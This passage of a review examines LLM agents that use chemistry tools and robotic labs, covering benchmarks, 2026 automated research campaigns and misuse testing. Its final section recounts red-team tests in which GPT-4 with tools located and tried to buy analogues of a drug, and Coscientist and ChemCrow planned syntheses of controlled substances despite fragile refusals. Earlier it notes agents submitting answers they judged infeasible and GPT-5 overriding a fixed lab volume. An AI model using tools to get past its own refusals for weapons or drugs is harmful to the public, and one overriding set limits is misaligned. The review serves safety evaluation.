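| Ling-3.0-Flash | 0.183 | 0.380 | 0.197 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.194 | 0.389 | 0.195 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.162 | 0.401 | 0.239 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.129 | 0.404 | 0.275 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.181 | 0.450 | 0.269 | 2.5 |
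| Hy3-295B-A21B | 0.211 | 0.458 | 0.247 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.220 | 0.469 | 0.249 | 2.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 0.195 | 0.509 | 0.314 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.220 | 0.527 | 0.307 | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.242 | 0.531 | 0.289 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.212 | 0.540 | 0.328 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.239 | 0.545 | 0.306 | 2.3 |

Every model at least roughly doubled its score with tools. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the weakest model without them, improved by the largest factor, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained the most points.

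Part of the difference comes from how the tasks are scored. The 50 tasks on reaction conditions give credit only for conditions the agent has tested, and 20 simulation tasks require output files from software, so a model without tools can hardly score on either. But these tasks account for less than 0.03 of GLM-5.3's gain of 0.306. The ablation also removes Python and the file-handling tools, so some of the remaining gain may come from ordinary programming rather than chemistry software. The table compares overall scores, so it doesn't show whether tools lowered scores on some kinds of task, as they did on ChemToolAgent's exam questions.

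### Whether stronger models gain more

Liu and colleagues observe that models that score higher with tools generally also gain more from them. This is almost bound to be true, because the score with tools is the score without tools plus the gain. The scores without tools differ by at most 0.113, so most of the differences between the scores with tools must come from the gains.

A better test compares the gain with the score *without* tools. The correlation across the 14 models is about 0.57, or 0.74 without Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Models that know more chemistry tend to gain more, as strict multiplication requires. But GPT-oss-120b and MiMo-V2.6-Flash score almost the same without tools, 0.194 and 0.195, and MiMo gained 0.314 while GPT-oss gained 0.195. Something other than unaided chemistry made the difference, possibly practice, since developers increasingly train models to use tools and some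 do so more than others.

Multiplication also requires the agent to beat the tools alone, and Crucible Bench has no such score. One of its published runs shows why this matters. GLM-5.3 had 600 seconds of computing time to find the energy difference between two forms of a molecule. A cheap method called MP2, extrapolated to a very detailed description of the electrons, gave −5.44 kilocalories per mole. A more accurate but much slower method was affordable only with a coarse description, where it gave −4.80 against MP2's −5.39. The agent combined the results in the usual way, adding the difference between the two methods to the detailed result:

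$$-5.44 + (-4.80 + 5.39) = -4.85$$

The agent submitted −4.8, within the permitted error of 1.0 from the reference value of −5.44. It timed one slow calculation before committing to more, and all ten finished within 573 seconds. A model without tools would not have to make that kind of decision. However, a script that ran only the fast method would have come closer to the reference value. The correction will help on other molecules, but without the script's average score we cannot tell how much the agent's judgement helped.

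No agent beat a simple baseline at predicting reaction yields to within ten percentage points. Always answering 83% scores 0.26, the same as the best agent. For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions was close enough. One of these reactions had a measured yield of 0.5%, but GLM-5.3 predicted 80% after considering whether an additive might disable the catalyst and dismissing the idea as "speculative".

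Results for choosing reaction conditions go against the trend. Ling-3.0-Flash, twelfth overall, did best with 0.464, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.333. In most of the Suzuki tasks, a simple ligand called triphenylphosphine gave the highest average yield. The three best models overall started with XPhos or SPhos, two more elaborate ligands, and rarely tried triphenylphosphine. They used their knowledge of chemistry to make a reasonable first guess, but then used too little of their budget to test alternatives.

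Tools limited performance less often here than in ChemToolAgent's specialised tasks. Many of the agents' errors occurred after the software had run correctly, so more accurate software would not have prevented them. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a molecule from its spectra, a tool reported that its preferred candidate had the wrong formula, but the model still ranked that candidate first, ahead of one with the right formula. In seven design tasks, no molecule could meet the stated constraints, and the correct response was to say so. The 14 models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after concluding that a constraint could not be met.

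### AutoLabs and the parts of one system

Crucible Bench keeps the scaffold fixed and changes the model. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) changed both. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a request in English into instructions for a liquid handler called Big Kahuna. The group compared 20 configurations on five experiments, running each one ten times. The configurations had one agent or several, with or without calculation tools and self-checks, and used GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini or both.

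Experts had written a correct protocol for each experiment. The group scored the generated steps by their F1 score, and the amounts in each vial by the root-mean-square error divided by the range of the correct amounts:

$$\text{nRMSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{X_{\max} - X_{\min}}$$

Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini throughout made the biggest difference, reducing the error in amounts by 75% in the single-agent versions and by 83% in the multi-agent ones. One experiment called for small concentrations of ethylene carbonate, which the robot had only as a 1% solution. A final volume of 500 microlitres at 0.6% needs 3 microlitres of the pure substance, or 300 microlitres of the solution. GPT-4o treated the solution as if it were pure, so a vial would get only 3 microlitres of solution, a hundredth of the right amount. A calculator can't correct this error, because the mistake is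 in how the model sets up the calculation.

Several reasoning agents with calculation tools and guided self-checks gave the best average result for amounts, an nRMSE of about 0.03. But a mixed version, in which o3-mini only clarified the request and GPT-4o did the rest, had a higher F1 score for the steps than the version that used o3-mini throughout (0.86 against 0.80). The version that used o3-mini throughout often split one addition of water into several, despite instructions not to. The mixed version made worse errors in amounts, partly because GPT-4o passed the wrong numbers to the calculation tools.

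Retrieval did not reliably improve results either. The group let the agent that interprets the request search a collection of earlier, validated procedures. According to R&D World, this helped with nearly all the experiments in one configuration but made the results worse in another, which Panapitiya and colleagues attribute to irrelevant or conflicting text in the retrieved procedures. ChemToolAgent had the same problem when a web search led it to replace a correct idea with a wrong one. Testing retrieval in only one configuration would have given a clear but misleading result.

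R&D World reports that an expert engineer who worked with AutoLabs improved its protocols, but that non-experts who answered its questions got less accurate protocols than the system produced on its own. The robot fully carried out two of the five experiments, so most of this evidence concerns written protocols, and it comes from a single laboratory and instrument.

### What newer models can do alone

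Models can now do some of the work that needed tools in 2023. GPT-4o got none of ChemToolAgent's 50 structure-to-name questions right, and none of its 50 name-to-structure questions. In the Oxford group's tests, GPT-5 without tools got a little under half right in each direction, and 71% of names when it didn't have to write SMILES. ChemToolAgent scored 64% on name-to-structure conversion with its tool. The tests used different molecules, so we can't rank the systems by these scores, but ChemToolAgent's tool might add little to GPT-5, whereas OPSIN would still add a good deal.

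A small model can also do such conversions. Yu and colleagues tested LlaSMol, a small open model that had received extra training on SMolInstruct's tasks. Without tools, it converted 60% of names to structures and predicted 56% of reactions correctly, compared with 0% and 12% for GPT-4o. A model's failure without tools therefore reflects its particular training, and a few months of work by others can produce a model that succeeds.

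Recall and reasoning have improved as well. Liu and colleagues note that the strongest models now outperform expert chemists on average on curated question sets. On Crucible Bench, however, the 2026 models scored only between 0.129 and 0.242 without tools. Some of that score probably comes from tasks that need little software, such as turning a written procedure into a structured protocol. If GLM-5.3 did as well on those tasks without tools as with them, they would account for 0.065 of its 0.239. The flagship models, which were not included, might score higher.

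Better models will probably reduce the need for tools that convert, look up or estimate, but they can't replace a measurement that nobody has made. Even a model good enough to guess the best conditions for a reaction on the first attempt would score zero on Crucible Bench's 50 optimisation tasks until it ran the experiment.

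## Research campaigns in automated laboratories in 2026

In 2023 ChemCrow and Coscientist each carried out a handful of syntheses, and none of the results influenced what the model ordered next. By 2026 several companies had connected newer models to laboratories that could run thousands of reactions, and the models used the measurements from each round to plan another. This comes much closer to the closed loop that King, and Gusev and colleagues, require of an autonomous laboratory, and it produced measurements that nobody had made before. It is hard to tell how much the model contributed to each result, because the research groups spent almost no laboratory time on comparison runs without it.

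### GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks: cheaper protein

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This technique makes a protein in a mixture of biochemicals instead of in living cells. The mixture contains a *lysate* (the contents of broken-open bacteria), a DNA template that encodes the protein, and many cheaper reagents such as salts, sugars and the building blocks of RNA. The best mixture is hard to predict because the ingredients affect one another, but the test protein glows green, so its yield is easy to measure.

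GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each containing four copies of 78 mixtures, plus controls. A program checked every design against the laboratory's rules, such as which reagents were in stock and how much of each a well could hold. Robots then dispensed the liquids, kept the plate warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. Software returned the yields to GPT-5 for the next round.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What changed |
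|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | First designs, made without any data |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Data from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents, most of them GPT-5's suggestions |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, a computer, analysis software, a rival group's paper, fuller data, a new DNA template, better lysate, no grading of designs |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Very little |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Designs graded against an expert rubric |

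The preprint gives a total of 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds, slightly more mixtures than the individual rounds add up to. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for the six rounds, but the preprint gives those figures for the whole project.

GPT-5 chose the mixtures, interpreted the results and suggested more than 20 new reagents. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, made the lysate and the DNA, bought the reagents and loaded the machines. In its notes on round 0, GPT-5 pointed out that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields. In response, the staff diluted some stock solutions and replaced others, which reduced the typical variation on a plate from over 40% to 17%.

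The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein. The best earlier recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, cost $698. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the protein it yields:

$$\frac{\$1676}{2.4\ \text{g}} \approx \$698 \text{ per gram}, \qquad \frac{\$1283}{3.04\ \text{g}} \approx \$422 \text{ per gram}$$

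The mixture became about $393 per litre cheaper, and the yield rose by 27%. The reagents account for only about $65 of that saving, if the preprint's reagent cost of $26 per gram applies to this mixture. The other $328 came from using less lysate and DNA. According to the methods section, the robots normally added the same fixed amounts of both to every well, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them. It contributed by finding reagents that gave a high yield despite the smaller amounts.

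Some of the higher yield may also have come from the staff's improved lysate. Smith and colleagues took the yield of the Stanford recipe from the published paper and report no run of that recipe with their own lysate and DNA. Such a run would have shown how much of the 27% was due to GPT-5's mixture.

The results improved sharply in round 3, when at least seven things changed at once. Smith and colleagues credit the combination, though they add that OpenAI had seen similar gains from tools on other benchmarks. When OpenAI describes this jump in its post, it mentions only the computer, the browser and the papers. GPT-5 could supply some of the relevant biochemistry without them. Before it had any of them, it had already suggested three kinds of reagent that were central to the Stanford recipe and that appear in all or nearly all of the best mixtures.

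Round 1 provides the clearest evidence that GPT-5 learned from the data, because it found a cheaper mixture than round 0 while testing less than a quarter as many. Testing more mixtures improves the best result even when the choices are random, as with random guesses in Coscientist's yield game, but round 1 tested fewer, so the number of tests can't explain the improvement. The lysate and DNA had not yet changed, though the better stock solutions may have helped. An optimisation algorithm might have learned just as much from the same data, and a suitable one was available, since other researchers had already used machine learning on cell-free synthesis.

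Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the success to round-the-clock experiments and shared data rather than superior intelligence. Kelly sells laboratory capacity, so he has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the campaign's results are consistent with it.

For the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a principal investigator and graded GPT-5's designs. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low grades, and costs kept falling after the group stopped the grading. This is the closest the campaign came to an ablation, and it suggests that the grader added little.

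Smith and colleagues conclude that hallucinations were rare, because only two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more reagents. In the other, its code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, and every well received only glucose and ribose. Both designs had passed the checking program. The group requested twice as many designs as they needed because they expected some to fail the check, but they don't report how many did. Two in 480 is therefore the error rate after the program had filtered the designs, and GPT-5's own error rate was probably much higher.

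The group also tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins. Six had yields high enough to detect with a standard laboratory method, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### GPT-5.4 and Maria: an additive for a difficult reaction

The Chan–Lam reaction uses copper to join a nitrogen atom to a carbon ring, a bond that occurs in many drugs. It works poorly when the nitrogen belongs to a primary sulfonamide. In *TEMPO improves generality and decreases oxidative deboronation*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues write that this is because sulfonamides react slowly and the other ingredient, a boronic acid, breaks down during the reaction.

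OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, a platform built by the company Molecule.one that combines its own AI system with a robotic laboratory. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes the project, which lasted from 4 March to 4 June:

1. Chemists wrote prompts that asked whether some general strategy could improve some class of reaction.
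2. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists read the highest-ranked ones and chose four to test.
3. Maria's AI turned each chosen proposal into detailed experiments, and chemists made small corrections. The largest was to exclude a solvent that might have reacted with some of the ingredients.
4. Maria's laboratory ran the reactions and its AI analysed them. GPT-5.4 then analysed the data again and proposed a second round.
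5. Chemists repeated some of the reactions by hand and wrote the paper.

The most successful proposal was to add a mild oxidant. Maria tested ten oxidants in 10,080 reactions, and one called TEMPO stood out. It raised the mean yield from 16.6% to 25.2% and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% from 15.6% to 37.5%. In the second round, a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked nearly as well.

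When chemists repeated the reaction by hand on 14 pairs of starting materials, the yield rose for 11 and more than doubled for eight. If TEMPO had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more increases would occur about 3% of the time:

$$\frac{\binom{14}{11}+\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}} = \frac{470}{16384} \approx 0.03$$

The eight doublings make chance an even less likely explanation. The evidence for TEMPO is therefore good, although no independent laboratory had repeated the result when OpenAI announced it. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told R&D World that the company had no plans to release the raw data.

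There is less evidence about GPT-5.4's role. Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, describes the discovery in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. GPT-5.4's first idea was about greener solvents, and it proposed TEMPO after chemists told it to keep the same starting materials but explore other conditions. It proposed TEMPO mainly as a *mechanistic probe*, a substance that helps reveal how a reaction works, which is how chemists already used it in Chan–Lam reactions. It predicted that TEMPO was unlikely to raise yields. Jastrzębski thinks that if the laboratory could have run fewer experiments, GPT-5.4 would probably have given TEMPO a lower priority and missed the discovery.

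If he is right, the result depended on both the model and the laboratory. GPT-5.4 suggested a candidate that chemists hadn't tested systematically, and the laboratory made it cheap enough to test something unlikely to work. But a chemist asked to list ten oxidants for the same robots might also have included TEMPO because it was a known probe. OpenAI reports that chemists found the suggestion surprising, and four outside experts considered the result novel, which makes that possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

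GPT-5.4 proposed the focus on primary sulfonamides, apparently drawing on the literature. The rewritten version of its reasoning that OpenAI published cites work by Gandhi and colleagues, who had already run 3,904 reactions of this kind. The campaign ran 10,080, about two and a half times as many. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* gives Maria's capacity as 12,000 experiments a week, enough to run all the campaign's reactions in six days. Most of the three months must have gone to other work, such as choosing proposals, preparing materials and checking results by hand.

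### Gemini 4 Argon: 384 experiments and one oversight

In October, Molecule.one repeated the exercise with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a harder goal. The researchers asked the model for valuable new reagents that would make a new kind of reaction possible, with every step in one container to save money. The most detailed account is IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese version of a TechCrunch report.

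Within three days of the start on 2 October, the system had a detailed plan to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks with a carbon–carbon bond. On 12 October Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments. Chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots started two days later. The reactions produced promising intermediates, but almost none of them lost the nitrogen.

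Chemists examined the products and found the cause. Two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. The one experiment that didn't use that pair worked. The chemists ran some tests and asked the system to replace the troublesome ingredient. In the next automated round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and in the last, six of seven one-pot reactions produced the intended change. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked on a wide range of starting materials.

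Jastrzębski's argument for running large numbers of experiments depends on the experiments differing from one another. Nearly all of the 384 experiments shared the same flaw, so together they amounted to a single test of it, and the one experiment without the pair was more informative than all the others combined. A trial of a few wells would have revealed the flaw at much lower cost.

UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* also reports that the AI misinterpreted some of the papers it cited. The researchers think more computing power could fix some of these weaknesses.

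The two Maria campaigns used the same laboratory, but the model, prompts, chemistry and goal all changed. The Gemini campaign took one month instead of three, but because of these other changes, that doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is better at chemistry.

### AutoDNA: many instruments, few decisions

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that carries out experiments with DNA and RNA. Four of its six agents plan procedures, search the literature, propose improvements and track reagents. A fifth writes code for the instruments, and the sixth runs it and checks the results.

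The coding agent first reads each instrument's documentation and reduces the instrument's controls to a few simple commands, described in English. For example, a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, gets one command to set the temperature and another to start. Wu and colleagues asked the agent to code a simple test for a genetic sequence, with and without these commands. It wrote working code when it had the commands, but only a code-like outline that no instrument could run when it didn't. The working code also closed the tubes before heating them, a step the procedure had not mentioned.

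This is the only comparison with and without a tool reported in detail for any of the four campaigns, but its outcome was predictable. A model can't guess the names of commands, as Coscientist's work with the heater–shaker had already shown. A person then ran the same test by hand on the same eight samples. The readings were equivalent and the same samples were positive, so AutoDNA saved labour on this test without giving a worse result.

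In the largest demonstration, a user asked AutoDNA to store a sentence in DNA and read it back. AutoDNA encoded the 46 characters in 78 short strands, made the strands, read their sequences and recovered the text. The process took 162.9 hours, or about three and a half hours per character. It used 25 instruments and had 9,365 steps, and people only refilled reagents.

The number of steps makes the task look more complicated than it was. Wu and colleagues count every command to an instrument as a step, and making a strand repeats the same cycle of commands for each letter. The agents had also worked out the synthesis procedure in an earlier experiment and only had to retrieve it. That earlier experiment had required more judgement. In four rounds of changes to the washing liquid, additives and concentrations, the agents raised the share of strands that grew correctly in each cycle from 93%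 to 98%. They then tried a shorter reaction time, saw the yield fall and stopped. For the eight-letter strands, an average of 97.7% per cycle gives

$$0.977^8 \approx 0.83$$

so about 83% of strands were complete. At the same rate, only about 10% of strands with 100 letters would be.

AutoDNA also shares its instruments between users. When one user's experiment needed a heater that another was using, the coding agent rewrote the procedure to use the thermal cycler instead. Running three requests this way took 304 minutes, compared with 473 minutes when they ran one after another. A strict queue is an easy baseline to beat, though, because an ordinary scheduling program could also have overlapped some of that work.

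### A common interface for laboratory instruments

AutoDNA's simplified commands work only in its own laboratory, and Ginkgo relied on software and protocols written by its own staff. Anyone connecting a model to different instruments has to repeat much of this work. Anthropic released the Model Hardware Standard as a research preview on 27 August 2026 to reduce that work (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*).

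Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes the standard's main component, a *driver*, which is software that translates between a computer and a device. Every driver uses the same basic commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. The user can add facts that the device's code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, by typing them in plain English or answering an agent's questions. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device measures, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Any model can use the standard if the device has a programmable interface.

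A common interface saves work because each device needs only one driver. If $m$ kinds of agent software must each work with $n$ instruments, separate connections take up to $m \times n$ pieces of code, while a shared standard takes about $m + n$. With three kinds of agent and 25 instruments, that is up to 75 pieces of code instead of about 28. A laboratory with one agent would save nothing by this count, but it could still reuse drivers written by a manufacturer or another laboratory. Several manufacturers have announced support for the standard. Anthropic claims that it cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, but doesn't publish measurements from matched laboratories.

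The early trials used varied equipment. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras on three incompatible computers, and experiments ran about three times faster than before. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. Anthropic's model Claude learned to align a laser by adjusting it and watching the effect through a camera, then wrote an ordinary script that aligns it with one command. Claude was then no longer needed for that task, just as NISPO had removed the need for Codex in chemical naming.

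The standard gives a model access to a device but little understanding of the physical world. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs until researchers explained that the cause was physical. People also still do much of the manual work after the instruments are connected. At Ginkgo, they had to grow the bacteria, prepare the stock solutions and fill the machines.

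### How the campaigns compare with 2023

| System | Physical experiments | What was new | Who chose the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCrow | Four robot syntheses, one new molecule made by hand | The molecule | Researchers |
| Coscientist | Two coupling reactions, plus smaller tests | No new chemistry | Researchers |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | 29,527 mixtures in six rounds | Cheaper mixtures | Researchers |
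| GPT-5.4 with Maria | 10,080 reactions in two rounds | An additive for a known reaction | GPT-5.4, within chemists' prompts |
| Gemini 4 Argon with Maria | 384, 96 and 7 in three automated rounds | A one-pot reaction | Gemini and Maria, within chemists' prompts |
| AutoDNA | One storage run of 9,365 steps, plus smaller tests | A more automated process | Researchers |

The change in scale is the easiest to establish. The chemistry is also more original, since ChemCrow's robot made only known compounds, while the Maria campaigns produced reactions that chemists considered worth publishing. Maria's models also proposed what to investigate, which neither 2023 system did in its physical experiments.

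Each experiment in 2026 needed far less human work than in 2023, but a whole campaign took more people, and they did different work. In Coscientist's coupling experiments, people moved plates by hand and analysed the products, jobs that robots now do. In 2026 they wrote steering prompts, chose among proposals, corrected plans, worked out why experiments had failed and prepared materials. The Ginkgo preprint has 46 authors from Ginkgo alone, of whom eight loaded and unloaded the machines and six monitored the equipment remotely.

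OpenAI's term "near-autonomous" fairly describes the work between an approved proposal and its results. It describes the start and end of the campaign less well, because chemists selected four proposals out of thousands and later confirmed the finding by hand.

### What a campaign without a control leaves open

As controls for the reactions, Maria ran Chan–Lam reactions with and without TEMPO, and every Ginkgo plate included wells that should make protein and wells that should not. These controls show that the chemistry works. To measure what the model contributed, a research group would also need a person or another system to design experiments for the same laboratory with the same budget. No group did this, so there is no score for the tools alone, and the gain from combining model and tools is unknown. No group gave the same task to a weaker model either, which is necessary to test for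 capability multiplication in the strict sense.

The Maria platform has its own AI, so a test without GPT-5.4 could take two forms. Maria's AI could propose research by itself, or chemists could write proposals for Maria to run, mixed with GPT-5.4's so that nobody in the laboratory knew which were which. Either comparison would need many more proposals than the four that were tested, of which OpenAI counts three as confirmed.

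The staff could have learned more from the Ginkgo campaign with very little extra work. They could have had an optimisation algorithm design some of the plates in each round from the same data. To separate the effect of GPT-5's tools from that of the new lysate and DNA, they could have repeated the best mixtures from round 2 with the new materials. A plate holds 78 mixtures, so this repeat would have taken one plate out of 580.

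## Misuse tests and the safeguards built into the systems

Before the preprints on ChemCrow and Coscientist appeared in April 2023, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could find and order chemicals when connected to the right tools. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to *red-team* it, or test it as an attacker would to find its flaws. More than 50 experts took part. Murgia (2023) reports in *OpenAI’s red team*, a Financial Times article, that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work and that most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

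### The chemistry test before GPT-4's release

One of the experts was Andrew White, who later developed ChemCrow with colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report on the model, describes the chemistry test without naming the tester, but the description closely matches what White told Murgia. The tester gave GPT-4 tools to search the literature and the web, look up a molecule's structure from its name, check whether a commercial catalogue sold a compound, and suggest feasible changes to a compound.

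The published example starts from dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, which the tester chose because it is harmless. GPT-4 had to find compounds that act on the same target in the body, modify one so that no patent covered it, and buy the result. If no supplier stocked it, GPT-4 was to draft an email to a company that makes compounds to order. GPT-4 searched the literature, picked a compound and passed its name to the modification tool. The tool accepts only chemical structures and returned an error, so GPT-4 looked up the structure and tried again. By combining the tools, it found alternatives that were for sale. OpenAI warns that someone could repeat the process starting from a dangerous compound.

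ChemCrow looks like a direct continuation of this exercise. It uses the same keywords for thoughts, actions and observations, and has equivalents of most of the tester's tools. Bran and colleagues added reaction prediction and synthesis planning, and later the robot.

OpenAI reported the test under "Interactions with other systems", separately from its section on weapons. For the weapons section, red teamers put questions to both GPT-4 and search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, and OpenAI judged that it would help people without scientific training most. But its answers were often vague or wrong, especially those with many steps, and the red teamers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

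The chemistry test was different because much of the result came from outside the model. GPT-4 on its own cannot check what a supplier currently has in stock or place an order. OpenAI argues that evaluators should also test models as parts of larger systems, because people use them that way.

The chemistry test has no baseline, though. The search engines in the weapons section show what a person could have found without GPT-4, but OpenAI doesn't report how long a chemist would have needed with the same catalogue and planner. White could presumably have used both himself. OpenAI also says it picked its examples by hand, and this one used an early version of GPT-4 with very little safety training. The example therefore shows that the combination could work, but not how often it did or how the released version would have responded.

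White told Murgia of the Financial Times that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon, and that with plug-ins it had also found a place to make it. This seems to conflict with the red teamers' failure to get new biochemical substances out of the model. The tools may explain the difference, or OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard than White did. Murgia doesn't report that anyone made or tested the compound, and a model can suggest a structure that is harmless, unstable or impossible to make.

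Murgia also writes that the findings allowed OpenAI to ensure such results would not appear in the public version. The Coscientist preprint, dated three days before her article, gives some reason to doubt that the problem was fully solved.

### Eleven prompts to Coscientist

Boiko and colleagues asked their system to make drugs in Schedules I and II of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, the two most tightly controlled categories, and known chemical weapons. They identified the substances by common name, systematic name, registry number or SMILES string, and checked whether the system planned a synthesis. Nobody carried out any of the plans.

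| Outcome | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a plan and looked for instructions to carry it out | 4 | 36% |
| Refused after a web search | 5 | 45% |
| Refused at once | 2 | 18% |

Boiko and colleagues call the 36% alarming, but they were more worried by the refusals. Five of the seven came only after a search had returned information about the substance, and they concluded that such refusals are fragile.

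The same five cases could also mean that web search made the system safer on this set of prompts. GPT-4 did not refuse these requests immediately, so without the search it might have written plans for some of them. The group does not report sending the same 11 prompts to GPT-4 without tools, so the study can't show whether tools made refusals more or less common.

Eleven prompts would have been too few to settle the question anyway. Suppose the bare model and the agent respond differently to $d$ of the prompts. If tools make no difference to refusals, each of those differences is equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all of them go the same way is

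$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{d}$$

If GPT-4 alone had refused all 11 requests, the result most damaging to the agent, the two would have differed on four requests. The formula then gives a p-value of 0.125, well above the usual limit of 0.05. Getting below that limit requires at least six differences in the same direction.

The 36% is also imprecise. If the prompts were a random sample of such requests, the 95% confidence interval would run from 11% to 69%. Narrowing it to about five points either side would take roughly

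$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.36 \times 0.64}{0.05^2} \approx 354$$

prompts. But the 11 were not a random sample, because the group chose them, and the type of substance and the way of naming it both varied between prompts. GPT-4 also chose its words with considerable randomness in Coscientist, so a second run of the same prompts might have given a different split. A larger study would need to run each prompt several times.

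The figure counts plans, not *correct* plans. Coscientist's plan for aspartame left a methyl group out of the product, and some of its plans for controlled substances may have had similar faults. The risk from one request depends on two separate probabilities:

$$P(\text{usable plan}) = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

Suppose a model without tools refuses half of all harmful requests and gets one plan in ten right when it answers, so it gives a usable plan for 5% of requests. An agent might refuse 64% of requests, as Coscientist did, but get half of its plans right because it can look things up. It would then give a usable plan for 18% of requests. Apart from Coscientist's refusal rate, these numbers are invented, but they show why a safety benchmark for scientific agents has to measure correctness as well as refusals. Evaluators can have experts assess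 the answers under controlled access and publish only the totals.

A benchmark also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, since a system that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Schedule II makes the two harder to separate because it includes medicines that doctors prescribe and licensed companies manufacture. A refusal that is right for most users would be wrong for a chemist at one of those companies, and the system can't reliably tell who is asking from the text of a request.

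ChemCrow's first preprint reports one task that GPT-4 declined without tools but ChemCrow carried out, a question about the hazards of making tetrahydrocannabinol. GPT-4 cited legal and ethical reasons for giving no specifics, while ChemCrow found a reaction. Bran and colleagues give this as an example of how tools can enable unintended use, and they write that a model's safeguards "become fragile" in systems like ChemCrow.

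This is only one case, and the tools may not be the cause. ChemCrow's prompt told GPT-4 to follow a fixed format and prefer tools to its own knowledge, and those instructions alone might have changed how it responded. Running the same scaffold with its tools disconnected would separate the two explanations. The user had also asked for safety information, so GPT-4 may have been too cautious. EvaluatorGPT's low grade doesn't show whether GPT-4 was too cautious, because a grader that rewards only completeness marks even justified refusals as failures.

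### ChemCrow's built-in checks

The version of ChemCrow published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* has three safety tools. ControlledChemicalCheck checks a molecule against the schedules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and a list of weapon precursors from the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. ExplosiveCheck looks in PubChem for an "Explosive" rating under the Globally Harmonized System, the international standard for hazard labels. SafetySummary summarizes PubChem's data on the dangers to the operator, the hazard labels, the environmental risks and whether the substance is controlled.

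The program runs the first two checks automatically when a user asks for a synthesis. If the molecule is on a control list, ChemCrow stops. Bran and colleagues describe their safeguards as a mix of hard-coded rules like this one and instructions in the prompt. A model can misread or ignore an instruction, as GPT-4 did with several correct tool outputs, but a rule in the program applies regardless of what the model writes.

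In the first preprint, Bran and colleagues warned that ChemCrow could search for compounds similar to a known chemical weapon, modify them and draft an email to a synthesis company. The checks in the journal version also address this risk. If the starting molecule is controlled, the agent stops and warns that proposing similar compounds is illegal and unethical.

A list only contains substances that somebody has already identified as dangerous, so ControlledChemicalCheck also computes the Tanimoto similarity between an unlisted molecule and every molecule on the lists. It gives a warning if the highest score exceeds 0.35, which is a low threshold. ChemCrow's new chromophore scored slightly higher than that against the three most similar molecules in the training data, which absorbed light at quite different wavelengths. If both calculations use the same kind of fragments, a score just above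 0.35 is weak evidence of how a molecule behaves.

A low threshold catches more dangerous molecules but also produces more false alarms. Let $p$ be the share of requests that involve a dangerous compound, $s$ the share of those that trigger a warning, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that do. The chance that a warning is justified is

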